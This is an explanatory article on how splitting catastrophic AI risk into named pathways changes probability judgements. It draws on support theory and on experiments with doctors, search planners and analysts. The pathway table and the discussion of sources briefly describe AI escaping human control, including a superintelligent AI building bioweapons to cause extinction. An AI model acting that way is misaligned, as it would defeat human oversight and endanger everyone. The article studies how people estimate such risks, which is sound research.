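# How splitting catastrophic AI risk into pathways affects probability judgements and willingness to reduce the risk

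## What is a pathway, and what should splitting a risk into pathways leave unchanged?

People often judge a catastrophe to be more probable when a question names some of the specific ways it could happen than when the question names it as a single event, even when both wordings cover exactly the same event. Psychologists have studied this *unpacking effect* since the 1970s, using medical diagnoses, causes of death and other ordinary uncertainties. It matters for risks from artificial intelligence (AI) because nearly every published figure for a catastrophic AI risk is a person's judgement, which may have been affected by how the question was worded.

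In September 2026 both kinds of description reached a mass audience within days. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that the leading companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed the warning and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), also on Axios, listed other people's *p(doom)*, the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. Elon Musk's was about 20%, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20%, and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99%. The article also had a bar chart of separate dangers for 2025 to 2030, with 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21% for weapons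 and cyberattacks, and 12.8% for false information.

Other outlets structured their explainers the same way. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) opened with the single figure and then described hacking, bioweapons and the seizure of missile-launch systems. A Wall Street Journal piece, reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, divided the fears into loss of control and human misuse.

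The bars in the chart and the single figures concern different events, so the bars are not a breakdown of those figures. The chart's data come from a 2026 study by Saeri, Graham and colleagues, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasons in between. For each named risk, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm. MIT FutureTech describes this procedure beside its *severity likelihood heatmap* of the results. The top level, "catastrophic", began at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democratic norms, whereas Hubinger was talking about the death of everyone. The period and the people answering also differed. Only a comparison that holds the event and the period fixed can show how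 the extra detail affects a judgement.

### Fixing the event

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses *catastrophe* to mean harm on the scale of several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global social and political order. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) defines an *existential catastrophe* more narrowly, as one from which humanity could never recover. Extinction is the obvious example, but a permanent dystopia also counts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three endpoints, more than one of which can happen: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may survive and even prosper but have lost any real say over the future.

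Two people who both quote a p(doom) of 10% may disagree a good deal about the world. Scribner notes that some people use the term to mean literal extinction, while others include collapse or loss of control over society.

The threshold for what counts as a catastrophe can greatly change the probability people give. Saeri and colleagues report that their panel gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030, while earlier forecasting tournaments produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for the same date. They attribute the gap to the definition of catastrophe, since one of those tournaments set its threshold at 800 million deaths. The definition surely explains a large part of the gap, but the respondents also differed, and the comparison cannot separate the two influences.

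### Lists and chains

A *pathway* is a specific route from a cause to a catastrophe. Chin describes six that come up often in the literature, and for each names a hazard (a potential source of harm), an event that releases it, and a consequence.

| Pathway | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Model with CBRN capabilities | Release of a CBRN agent | Mass injury and death |
| Cyber offence | Model with offensive cyber capabilities | Cyberattack | Damaged infrastructure, broken supply chains, more conflict between states |
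| Sudden loss of control | Superintelligent AI | AI makes bioweapons and drones | Human extinction |
| Gradual loss of control | AIs with general capabilities | AI displaces human labour | Humans lose autonomy |
| Environmental risk | Energy-hungry data centres | Greater use of carbon-intensive power | Environmental harm |
| Geopolitical risk | Destabilised relations between states | Almost any trigger | International conflict and war |

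"AI causes a catastrophe" is a *packed description* because it names the event but none of the ways it could happen. "AI causes a catastrophe through CBRN weapons, cyber offence, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage, geopolitical conflict, or in any other way" is an *unpacked description* of the same event. The six named routes form an *any-of list*, meaning that any one of them is enough to cause the catastrophe.

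The unpacked description ends with "any other way", the *residual category*, which makes the list complete. Chin states that the six risks are not exhaustive and mentions several more in passing, among them nanoweapons, lethal autonomous weapons and AI surveillance by an authoritarian state. Without the residual category, the list covers a smaller event than the packed description does, so a careful judge should consider it no more probable than the packed description, and usually less.

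The severity threshold also has to stay the same. "Environmental harm" in the table could mean something far short of a catastrophe, so a person judging that pathway has to judge environmental harm *of catastrophic size*. If the threshold is lower for some pathways, the list covers a wider event than the original risk.

A pathway can itself be split into successive steps. In Chin's biological scenario, roughly, a developer builds and deploys a biological design tool, a malicious actor uses it to help design an agent, the actor produces and releases the agent, and mass harm follows. This is an *all-of chain*, because catastrophe occurs by this route only if every step happens. Sienicki and Sienicki extend such chains to existential catastrophe, which also requires intervention to fail and then recovery to fail. They insist that each step needs its own argument; evidence that a system can do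 something dangerous, for example, supports only one step.

A chain of steps matches its pathway only if every version of the pathway passes through those steps. Otherwise it describes a special case, which people should judge less likely than the whole pathway. For example, each of Chin's flowcharts depicts one scenario, but a biological catastrophe involving AI could happen without a design tool.

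### Pathways that run into each other

Published lists of pathways rarely consist of separate alternatives. Hendrycks and colleagues divide catastrophic AI risk into four sources: malicious use, an AI race between companies or states, organisational accidents, and "rogue AIs" that escape human control. They then describe how these sources can combine. For example, a company under competitive pressure spends less on information security, one of its systems leaks, and someone with bad intentions gets hold of it. That single disaster involves three of the four sources. They also note that some of the catastrophes they outline are mutually exclusive.

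The categories in the September 2026 bar chart also overlap. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", the two tallest bars. They did not ask for the probability that at least one catastrophe occurs, and they warn readers not to infer that it is high, because the outcomes are probably correlated.

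Pathways may overlap, because two can both happen or can share a cause. Their probabilities therefore cannot simply be added to get the total risk, and pathway figures that add up to more than the packed figure are not necessarily inconsistent.

### What a consistent judge does

If a packed and an unpacked description cover exactly the same event, a consistent judge gives each description as a whole the same probability and would pay the same to remove the risk under either one. This holds even if the pathways overlap, because in both cases the judge is estimating the probability that the catastrophe happens at all.

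*The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* (Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, 1997) uses homicide as an example. Every homicide is committed by an acquaintance or a stranger, so "homicide" and "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" describe the same cases and should be given the same probability. People often give them different probabilities. Support theory, set out in Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994), explains this by attaching judged probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves.

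The second half of the benchmark, about payment, rests on invariance, the principle that different descriptions of the same decision problem should not change anyone's preferences. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, consider this principle essential to a theory of rational choice but false as a description of how people choose. Under invariance, someone who would pay $100 for a programme that removes the whole risk of "an AI catastrophe" should pay the same when the risk is described as a complete list of pathways. They can pay less for a programme that blocks only one pathway without violating invariance, because that programme leaves the other pathways open.

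### When a higher estimate is learning

The one good reason to give the unpacked description a higher probability is that it may tell readers about a route they left out of their first estimate. Someone who has only ever pictured a robot uprising, for example, could sensibly raise their estimate after reading that people could gradually lose control of their societies through economic dependence. The same applies to a route the reader knew about but had forgotten. If the reader already had every route in mind, and the number rose only because the list made some of them more vivid, the increase is an *inconsistency*.

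Two experiments by Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, show that it can be hard or easy to tell whether a more detailed description changed people's judgements by reminding them of something they had overlooked. In the first, 148 medical students read about a woman with lupus, a fever and a headache. Half of them then read that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". The other half read the same sentence with sinusitis among five possibilities, some of them dangerous conditions inside the skull. In the first group, 20% thought a head scan was advisable, compared with 32% in the second. Redelmeier and colleagues hold that the answers should logically be the same, since both versions describe the same patient. But the longer sentence may have reminded some students, who were still learning medicine, of diseases they had overlooked,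 and they would not have been wrong to change their minds for that reason.

That defence is much weaker for the second experiment. Fifty-two expert physicians read about a 67-year-old man admitted with a heart attack, and each judged the probability of one of four outcomes: death in hospital, death within a year of leaving, survival for between one and ten years, or survival beyond ten. Exactly one of these must happen, so the average judgements should add up to 100%, but they added up to 164%. Physicians don't need reminding that a patient might live for five years, and these physicians knew that colleagues were judging the other outcomes.

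People may also infer that a possibility is fairly likely because someone put it on a list, and this kind of learning is harder to classify. Redelmeier and colleagues concluded that this inference could contribute to the effect without fully explaining it. The inference deserves some caution with AI pathways, because Chin chose most of the six partly for being commonly discussed, and frequent discussion is weak evidence of high probability.

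A simple way to tell the two apart is to ask the packed question again after the person has read the list. Someone who learned from the list will now give the higher estimate for the packed question too, while someone who returns to the old, lower number is assigning two probabilities to one event. Which of these happens probably depends on the audience. Many people who first encountered p(doom) in September 2026 had a lot to learn from a list of pathways, whereas researchers who work on these pathways every day had almost nothing to learn.

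### Why the wording has practical consequences

For many hazards, people can check their judgements against past cases. An insurer who words a question about house fires badly can still count the fires. There are no past AI catastrophes to count. Chin pairs each pathway with a historical precedent, but none of the precedents was a global catastrophe. The precedent for biological attack is the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. For cyber offence it is Stuxnet, the worm that reportedly wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant. For gradual loss of control it is the 2010 "Flash Crash", in which US share prices collapsed and recovered in under half an hour. Chin does not attempt to turn these precedents into probabilities. Hinton told CNN that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling".

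Officials and funders still have to act on these numbers. Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, which would probably trigger mandatory safeguards, and 18 of their 24 risks reach that level. They also concede that their figures summarise belief and that small changes to the severity scale could push individual risks across the line. The choice of categories could plausibly do the same. If naming a danger separately raises its judged probability, some of the 18 may reach 10% only because of how the study divided the risks. The study did not ask a packed question that could be used to check this.

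How a risk is described also affects which remedies come to mind. A bill before Congress in September 2026, from Representatives Nathaniel Moran and Ted Lieu, would require "kill switches" in powerful AI systems, according to the Hindustan Times reprint. Kill switches are a remedy for loss of control and would do less about a person who misuses a system that is working as its user intends. Senator Bernie Sanders' bill would ban the development of superintelligence until a federal regulator has set safety rules, according to the L.A. Times, so it would address several pathways at once. A list of pathways helps a legislator choose between the two bills in a way that a single p(doom) does not, which is a sound reason to want the list even if it also distorts the estimate.

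## Why does naming the pathways usually raise the judged probability?

Naming the pathways usually raises the judged probability because people judge a risk by the evidence its description brings to mind, and a longer description tends to bring more to mind. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler formalized this idea as support theory in 1994, and Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky revised the theory in *Unpacking, Repacking, and Anchoring* (1997).

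### The formula

Suppose a person has to judge between a hypothesis, H, and an alternative, A, knowing that exactly one of them is true. Under support theory, the judged probability of H is

P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

where s(H) and s(A) stand for *support*, the strength of the evidence that each description brings to mind. Koehler and colleagues explain that support can come from data, such as a homicide rate, or from an impression, such as how much a student resembles a stereotypical engineer. Support has no unit, and only the ratio between the two values matters.

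In an invented example, a reader's support for "AI causes a catastrophe" is 1 and their support for "AI does not cause a catastrophe" is 19, so they judge the probability of catastrophe to be 1/20, or 5%. When the question names several pathways, the reader thinks of twice as much evidence for catastrophe. Support for catastrophe rises to 2 while support for no catastrophe stays at 19, so the judged probability rises to 2/21, or about 9.5%.

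Doubling the support for H always doubles its odds, but this raises small probabilities proportionally more than large ones. It takes a 50% judgement to 67%, but a 95% judgement only to 97%. Many estimates of AI catastrophe are low, so the wording can change them most in relative terms.

The formula also predicts that listing ways to avoid a catastrophe lowers its judged probability. Suppose the question mentions companies slowing down or governments imposing safeguards, and support for "no catastrophe" doubles to 38. The judged probability of catastrophe then falls from 5% to 2.6%. Tversky and Koehler's experiments in *Support Theory* confirmed the predicted shifts in both directions. A list like Chin's, which details only the ways things could go wrong, should therefore push judgements upwards.

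### One longer question or several short ones

A researcher can name the pathways inside a single question and collect one number, or ask for a separate number for each pathway and add them up. Support theory allows the two methods to give different answers. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, write the assumption as

s(C) ≤ s(C1 or C2) ≤ s(C1) + s(C2)

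where C is the packed description, "C1 or C2" is a single question that names both parts, and the right-hand side adds the supports that C1 and C2 have when people judge each one alone. Tversky and Koehler's original version treated the last two quantities as equal. Rottenstreich and Tversky loosened this, because separate judgements often added up to more than one judgement of the full list.

Psychologists use the word *subadditivity* for the pattern in which the judged probability of the whole is smaller than the sum of the judged probabilities of its parts. In the invented example, suppose that misuse has a support of 1.2 when the reader judges it alone, and loss of control has 1.1, while the support on the other side stays at about 19. The two answers are 5.9% and 5.5%, which add up to 11.4%. One reader could thus give 5%, 9.5% or 11.4% for the same risk, depending on how a researcher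 asked. (This assumes that the two pathways cannot both happen. If they can, part of the excess is legitimate.)

Separate judgements add up to too much because each question lumps the other possibilities together. Brenner and Koehler use the example of five films competing for an Oscar. If all five have equal support, each should get 20%. But someone who judges only the first film compares it with "some other film", a vague category that gets less support than the four films would if considered one by one. If the vague category gets half as much, the first film gets 1/(1 + 2), or 33%, and five such answers add up to 167%.

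Koehler and colleagues suggest that this discount grows with the strength of the option named in the question. In their formula, the vague alternative keeps a fraction w = 1 − βs(A) of its support, where A is now the named option and β is a positive constant. When the named option seems strong, people consider everything else less carefully.

They tested this on 115 Stanford students and staff. Given one course that a college student had taken, each participant judged the probability of each of four majors: economics, political science, psychology and sociology. The participants knew that the student had one of these majors, and the instructions explained that a 35% chance of one major leaves a 65% chance of some other. Even so, only 7 of the 115 gave probabilities that added up to 100% or less. The totals were larger for courses that fit all four majors, such as statistics, than for courses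 that fit none of them well, such as modern physics.

For AI, this means that news of more capable systems could inflate the sum of separate judgements, because it makes every pathway look more plausible at once. But some of that increase would be justified, because several AI pathways can all become more likely as "no catastrophe" becomes less likely. The probabilities of a student having each of four majors can't all properly rise together, because the student must have exactly one.

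Koehler and colleagues also had a separate group of 46 students rate how closely French literature relates to the social sciences. The average rating was 3.36 out of 10 for the social sciences as a whole and about 2.8 across the four individual subjects, of which sociology was rated highest, at 3.50. The students seem to have judged the packed category by its best-fitting subject. Someone who hears "AI catastrophe" may likewise picture the route they find most likely and judge the whole risk by it.

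### Causes of death

In the best-known test of support theory, by Tversky and Koehler, people judged that 58% of deaths in the United States come from natural causes. When other participants judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%.

The higher figure was also closer to the truth. Disease caused about 92% of deaths from disease, accident, homicide and suicide combined, according to official figures from the 1970s reproduced in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). Subadditivity shows that a set of judgements is inconsistent, but not which of them is wrong. A higher figure from an unpacked question about AI risk could therefore be more or less accurate than the packed one.

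Doctors show the same pattern in their own field. Redelmeier and colleagues described a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others were given a longer list, which added appendicitis and two more diagnoses to these options. All the doctors knew that the patient had only one condition.

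Doctors given the short list put 50% on "none of the above", while those given the long list put a total of 69% on the possibilities covered by that entry. The extra 19 points came from the diagnoses named on both lists, with gastroenteritis falling from 31% to 16%. Pain in that part of the abdomen is a textbook sign of appendicitis, so it is unlikely that many of these doctors had never considered it.

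### The car that would not start

Engineers use *fault trees*, diagrams that sort the things that could go wrong with a system into branches, to estimate how often it will fail. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied what happens when a tree leaves branches out. They gave college students a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start, and asked how many of every 100 failures each branch caused. One group saw six named causes and a seventh branch for all other problems. Two other groups saw trees with only three named causes, plus "all other problems". The same researchers give the students' average answers in *Facts vs. Fears*:

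| Cause of failure | Full tree (93 students) | Tree without starting, ignition and mischief (29 students) | Tree without battery, fuel and engine (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
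| What "all other problems" should have been | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

Students who saw a shortened tree should have added the probability of the missing causes to "all other problems". They added only a small part of it and assigned most of the rest to the causes still listed. Professional mechanics, with about 15 years' experience on average, did only a little better. Those who saw a shortened tree assigned 21.5% to "all other problems", while the answers of mechanics who saw the full tree implied 44.1%.

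These figures are shares of failures, which always add up to 100%, so they can't show whether a longer list makes failure itself seem more likely. In a second study by Slovic and colleagues, people who had seen the full tree gave a higher estimate of how often cars fail to start, from all causes combined, than people who had seen a shortened tree. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a cause more important when the tree split it into two branches.

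A residual category makes a list logically complete, but it doesn't make people treat the list as complete. Someone who reads Chin's six AI pathways followed by "any other way" will probably assign too little probability to the last entry. That underestimate can matter, because disasters do happen in ways that engineers left out. Slovic and colleagues cite the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single fire disabled all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran close together.

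Expertise reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. In an experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject of a fault tree were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but neither group adjusted fully for the missing branches.

### Lawyers, search planners and political experts

Fox and Birke (2002), in *Forecasting Trial Outcomes*, ran six studies in which experienced lawyers judged how trials would end or advised on whether to accept a settlement. The lawyers assigned higher probabilities to outcomes when the description broke them into specific possibilities. This is evidence against the explanation that the extra detail was informative, since practising litigators already know the ways a case can end.

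In *Cognition in the woods*, Hill (2012) tested people whose probability judgements decide where rescue teams look for missing hikers and hunters. These search planners draw a search area on a map, divide it into segments and assign each segment a probability, leaving some for the "rest of the world" outside the area. Hill holds that searches most often fail to find someone in reasonable time because the person had left the search area and the planners were slow to extend it.

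Hill gave 32 trained men at a rescue conference a map and a story about a lost deer hunter. Each man first estimated the probability that the hunter was inside the search area and the probability that he had left it. Half of them then judged five segments inside the area, one at a time, and the other half judged five ways the hunter could have got out. All of them then answered the original questions again.

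The planners who judged the five ways out had first given a 19% chance that the hunter had left, but their five answers added up to 72% on average. Among the planners who judged segments, the average was 82% for the whole area but 107% for the sum of its parts, which is impossible because the total can't exceed 100%. Of all 32 planners, 25 gave probabilities for the parts that added up to more than their own figure for the whole.

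The planners who had just put 72% on five ways out gave 22% when they judged the whole possibility again, only slightly up from 19%. If they had learned something from the list, their second answer should have risen much more. They may partly have wanted to stay consistent with the number they had given a few minutes before, and with 16 people in each group the averages are rough. Still, only 11 of the 32 raised their estimate of the whole after judging its parts, so most of the gap looks like inconsistency.

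Experienced planners were not immune: eight of the 16 most experienced raised their estimate of the whole, compared with three of the 16 least experienced, though a difference that size could be due to chance.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock reports a similar effect among political experts in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked specialists to imagine different futures for Canada, including one in which Quebec seceded, and for Japan. After they had worked through detailed scenarios, the probabilities they gave to competing futures added up to more than 100%.

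Tetlock sorted experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most events through one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many. Foxes were better forecasters overall, but the scenarios inflated their estimates more because they were more willing to entertain each one, while hedgehogs dismissed scenarios that did not fit their theory. Scenario exercises about AI may therefore most affect the open-minded people whose judgement we would otherwise trust most.

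### When a story seems likelier than its ending

The examples so far split an event into alternatives, but a description can also add detail by adding a step. When every step must happen, an extra step can only lower the probability or leave it unchanged. Yet people often judge the longer chain of steps to be more probable, a mistake psychologists call the *conjunction fallacy*.

Tversky and Kahneman gave a striking demonstration in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, they asked 115 professional analysts to estimate the probability of certain events in 1983. One group considered a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Another considered a Russian invasion of Poland together with a complete suspension of relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14%, and the second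 group's was 0.47%. (These are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating.)

A Russian invasion of Poland together with a breakdown in relations can't be more probable than a breakdown in relations alone, because the breakdown happens in both cases. But the invasion gives the breakdown a cause, which makes the story easier to believe. In support theory's terms, the breakdown with an invasion had more support than the breakdown in general, even though it is only one part of it.

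The same study included a question closer to catastrophic risk. Students gave an average probability of 3.1% to an earthquake in California that causes a flood and drowns more than 1,000 people. Other students gave an average of 2.2% to a flood anywhere in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people.

People can reasonably give a higher probability when they see a complete list of pathways, any of which would be enough, because the list may include one they had overlooked. This explanation justifies the higher estimate less well for the analysts who read about Poland. They may also have learned of a cause they had overlooked, but that should have raised their estimate for a breakdown from any cause by at least as much.

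Accounts of AI catastrophe often work like the Poland question. Each step in Chin's biological scenario makes the story more coherent but also narrows the event it describes. A reader who finds the scenario convincing may give this one route a higher probability than they would have given all AI catastrophes together.

### The pull towards equal shares

When people divide 100% among a set of categories, they tend to lean towards equal shares. Fox and Clemen named this tendency *partition dependence* in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), because the answers depend on how the possibilities are partitioned. They suggest that people start from an equal split and adjust it for what they know, but not far enough.

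Suppose someone believes there is a 5% chance of catastrophe, but their answer is a weighted average of that belief (80%) and an equal split across the categories they are shown (20%). If the categories are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the equal split gives catastrophe 50%, so they answer 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14%. If the categories are five mutually exclusive pathways and "no catastrophe", the equal split gives catastrophe five sixths, or about 83%, so their answers for the five pathways add up to 0.2 × 83% + 0.8 × 5%, or about 21%.

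Fox and Clemen found partition dependence in five studies, both for separate events and for numerical quantities. The effect was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but it persisted among leading experts in decision analysis, the field that advises organisations on how to collect such probabilities. It may also have affected the Delphi study of AI risks, in which experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm.

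Fox and Clemen discuss the fault-tree results as a case of partition dependence, but the pull towards equal shares can't account for all of the students' answers. An equal share is 14% with seven branches and 25% with four, so shortening the tree should raise the probability given to each remaining cause. Even someone who ignored their own beliefs and split the four branches evenly would have put 25% on "all other problems". The students put 14% and 22.7% there, when, judging by the full tree, they should have put 47% and 61%. Something besides the pull towards equal shares must have lowered their estimates for the vague category.

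### Rival explanations

Support theory describes the pattern, but researchers still disagree about what causes it. The proposed explanations are compatible, and some fit certain experiments much better than others.

Naming the pathways can remind people of possibilities they had forgotten. This fits people's habit of judging things to be common when examples come easily to mind. Slovic and colleagues report that Americans thought homicide killed about as many people as stroke, which killed about 11 times as many, and that people's estimates for 41 causes of death correlated with how often two newspapers reported them. The newspapers may have been following public interest as well as shaping it. Slovic and colleagues also mention the scientists who raised the remote dangers of recombinant DNA research in the 1970s and soon regretted it, because public discussion made the hypothetical dangers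 seem larger.

Memory can't fully explain the effect. In Redelmeier and colleagues' heart-attack case, doctors' average probabilities for four outcomes added up to 164%, though there was nothing to forget. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, tested memory directly with 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States. Before answering a packed question, some students memorised a list of words that included an example of the category they were about to judge. This should have brought the example to mind, but it did not raise their estimates, which averaged 55.1% when the example was typical and 55.0% when it was unusual, against 56.2% for students who had seen no list.

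Naming a possibility can draw attention to it and so give it more weight, even when the person already knew of it. Redelmeier and colleagues prefer this explanation for the heart-attack case, and it would also apply to lawyers and to AI researchers who know the pathways well. It is harder to test than the memory account because an experimenter can't easily observe how much weight a person gives to something they already know.

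**Hints taken from the question.** People may reasonably assume that a researcher would not ask about something absurd. Russo and Kolzow examined a version of this for the fault tree in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) by varying how credible the cover story was. Someone who trusts the researcher may assume the tree includes all the important causes, and so assign little probability to any others.

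Tversky and Koehler ruled out hints as the only cause by asking people to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples who have that many children. People could tell that the digit was not a hint about family size, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

Redelmeier and colleagues asked 149 medical students about the heart-attack patient. Half estimated the chance that he would survive his stay in hospital, and half estimated the chance that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. If people simply inflated the probability of whatever a question asked about, the total should have been above 100%. The inflation appears when there are three or more possibilities and some of them are grouped into the alternative without being named.

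These experiments removed the hint by design. Hints probably matter more outside the laboratory, where people who have studied the subject draw up the list.

**Random noise.** Fintan Costello and Paul Watts, in *Surprisingly Rational* (2014), suggest that people follow the rules of probability but make random errors when they count the cases they remember. Suppose an event occurs in a share P of the remembered cases, and the person misreads each case with probability d. They correctly count P(1 − d) and wrongly count (1 − P)d, so their average estimate is

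(1 − 2d)P + d

The errors push low probabilities up, because there are many more non-events to misread as events than the reverse. If P is 5% and the error rate d is 3%, the average estimate is 7.7%. If that 5% is split into six mutually exclusive pathways, each estimate has its own 3% added, and the six estimates sum to 22.7%. This increase occurs even if people aren't biased towards any pathway and don't infer anything about the risk from how the question is asked.

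The noise account explains why separate judgements of many small risks have such a high total. It also explains why the survival and death estimates added up to 99%, since the errors cancel for two complementary events. It is less able to explain why listing the pathways in a single question would raise the estimate. The packed and unpacked questions have the same P, so their average answers should be the same unless people make more errors with longer questions.

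Noise of this kind could also explain part of the heart-attack result, but not all of it. Under the formula, the average estimates for four exclusive outcomes that cover every possibility add up to 100% + 2d, so the doctors' total of 164% would require d to be 32%. No average estimate could then be below 32%, but the doctors' average for death in hospital was 14%.

**Mental sampling.** Another group of theories holds that people can't think of every possibility, so they judge from the few they happen to think of. Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman set out one version in *Where Do Hypotheses Come From?* (2017). In their model, a person begins with the possibilities named in the question and moves step by step to related ones. If the question names typical examples, the person starts near other likely possibilities and finds more of them before stopping, so the estimate rises. If it names odd examples,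 the person starts among unlikely possibilities and finds fewer likely ones, which explains why unpacking sometimes lowers an estimate.

*The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) proposes a related theory about small samples. A person who imagines ten futures and finds no catastrophe shifts the count a little towards the middle instead of answering zero. For example, they might add half a case each to "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" and answer 0.5/11, or about 4.5%. Repeating this for six pathways gives a total of about 27%, even though the person imagined no catastrophes.

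Mental sampling seems the most promising of these accounts because it explains why judged probabilities can rise or fall, and why they are noisy. For AI risk, the theories differ mainly in what they predict for specialists. If memory cues were the main cause, specialists who already know every pathway would show little effect. If noise or small samples matter, specialists will also give inflated totals when a survey asks them about many unlikely pathways one at a time.

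### How well the result has held up

Studies in many fields have repeatedly found this excess when separate judgements are added up. Besides the studies of doctors, lawyers and search planners, Koehler and colleagues cite one of options traders. Hill cites a 2003 study by Cahan and colleagues in which 65% of physicians gave totals that were too high when estimating the probabilities of possible causes of a patient's chest pain. According to Tversky and Koehler, the excess is smaller when people estimate frequencies, such as how many deaths in a hundred, than when they estimate the probability of a single case.

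The rise within a single question is less dependable. Hadjichristidis and colleagues point out that Rottenstreich and Tversky predicted it in three of their problems but found it in only two. These were the homicide question and one about a trial ending without a guilty verdict, which people judged more likely when the question mentioned a hung jury. In Hadjichristidis and colleagues' own experiment, naming a typical example barely changed the estimate. Students gave 57.3% on average, compared with 56.2% for the packed question. Naming an unusual example lowered the estimate.

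In a doctoral dissertation, *Testing the Nonextensionality of Support Theory*, Kramer (2003) spelled out all the competing hypotheses at once and found increases in judged probability too small to be statistically significant. The formula implies roughly this result, since extra support on both sides of a question largely cancels out. The result also suggests that a question describing both how an AI catastrophe might happen and how the world might avoid one would show a smaller unpacking effect.

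## When does splitting a risk lower the judged probability?

Splitting a risk can also lower its judged probability. This can happen when the named pathways are less plausible than the ones people would have thought of on their own, when a question lists ways to avoid the catastrophe, or when someone splits the risk into steps that must all occur and multiplies their probabilities. The best-known numerical breakdown of AI risk uses this last method, and critics argue that this is partly why its total is low.

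### Weak or similar examples

Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment*, found that people judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease", though both phrases cover the same deaths. As Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai recount in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Sloman and colleagues suggested that people interpret both descriptions narrowly. Someone who reads "a disease" thinks of typical ones, presumably heart disease and cancer. Someone who reads the longer phrase thinks mainly of the three diseases it names instead of the typical ones.

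On this account, naming typical examples should change little, because people would have thought of them anyway. Naming unusual examples should lower the estimate if they seem unlikely and raise it if they seem likely. Sloman and colleagues found all three patterns.

The previous section's invented reader had a support of 1 for catastrophe and 19 for no catastrophe, which gave a 5% chance of catastrophe. Suppose this reader is instead asked about a catastrophe "through the carbon emissions of data centres, or in any other way". Environmental harm is on Chin's list of six pathways, but few people would think of it first. If naming it keeps the reader from thinking of engineered pandemics and runaway systems, as they usually would, support for catastrophe might fall to 0.4, and the judged probability to 0.4/19.4, or about 2%. Support theory doesn't allow this drop, because it assumes that a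 description naming some of the parts has at least as much support as the packed one.

A drop in judged probability is harder to defend as learning than a rise. A list may remind people of a pathway they had overlooked, but an extra pathway can't make catastrophe less likely overall. The best defence is that readers may assume the listed pathways are the strongest the author could find, and reasonably worry less if those look weak.

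Judged probability also depends on how varied the listed examples are. In a pilot experiment, Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked 86 Italians to judge the probability of 12 events, such as a randomly chosen person taking a holiday in a European country. One group read "Switzerland, Germany, Austria, or some other European country", and another read the more varied "Portugal, Ireland, Austria, or some other European country". Average estimates were higher for the varied lists than for the similar ones, and the average for the packed description fell between the two. Each group had only 26 to 30 people, but varied lists produced higher estimates overall across four experiments with 1,115 people.

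The researchers considered two explanations. A varied list may lead people to think of more members of the category, since Helsinki reminds them of Stockholm and Marseilles reminds them of Genoa. Alternatively, people who read "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague, or some other European city" may think the question is about Eastern Europe, in which case their lower answer would be sensible for the question they understood.

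An AI survey may therefore get lower probability estimates if it lists a pandemic virus, a nerve agent and a dirty bomb, followed by "or any other way", than if it lists a pandemic virus, a collapsed power grid and a gradual loss of control. People who see only weapons listed may forget the routes that don't involve a weapon, or think the question excludes them.

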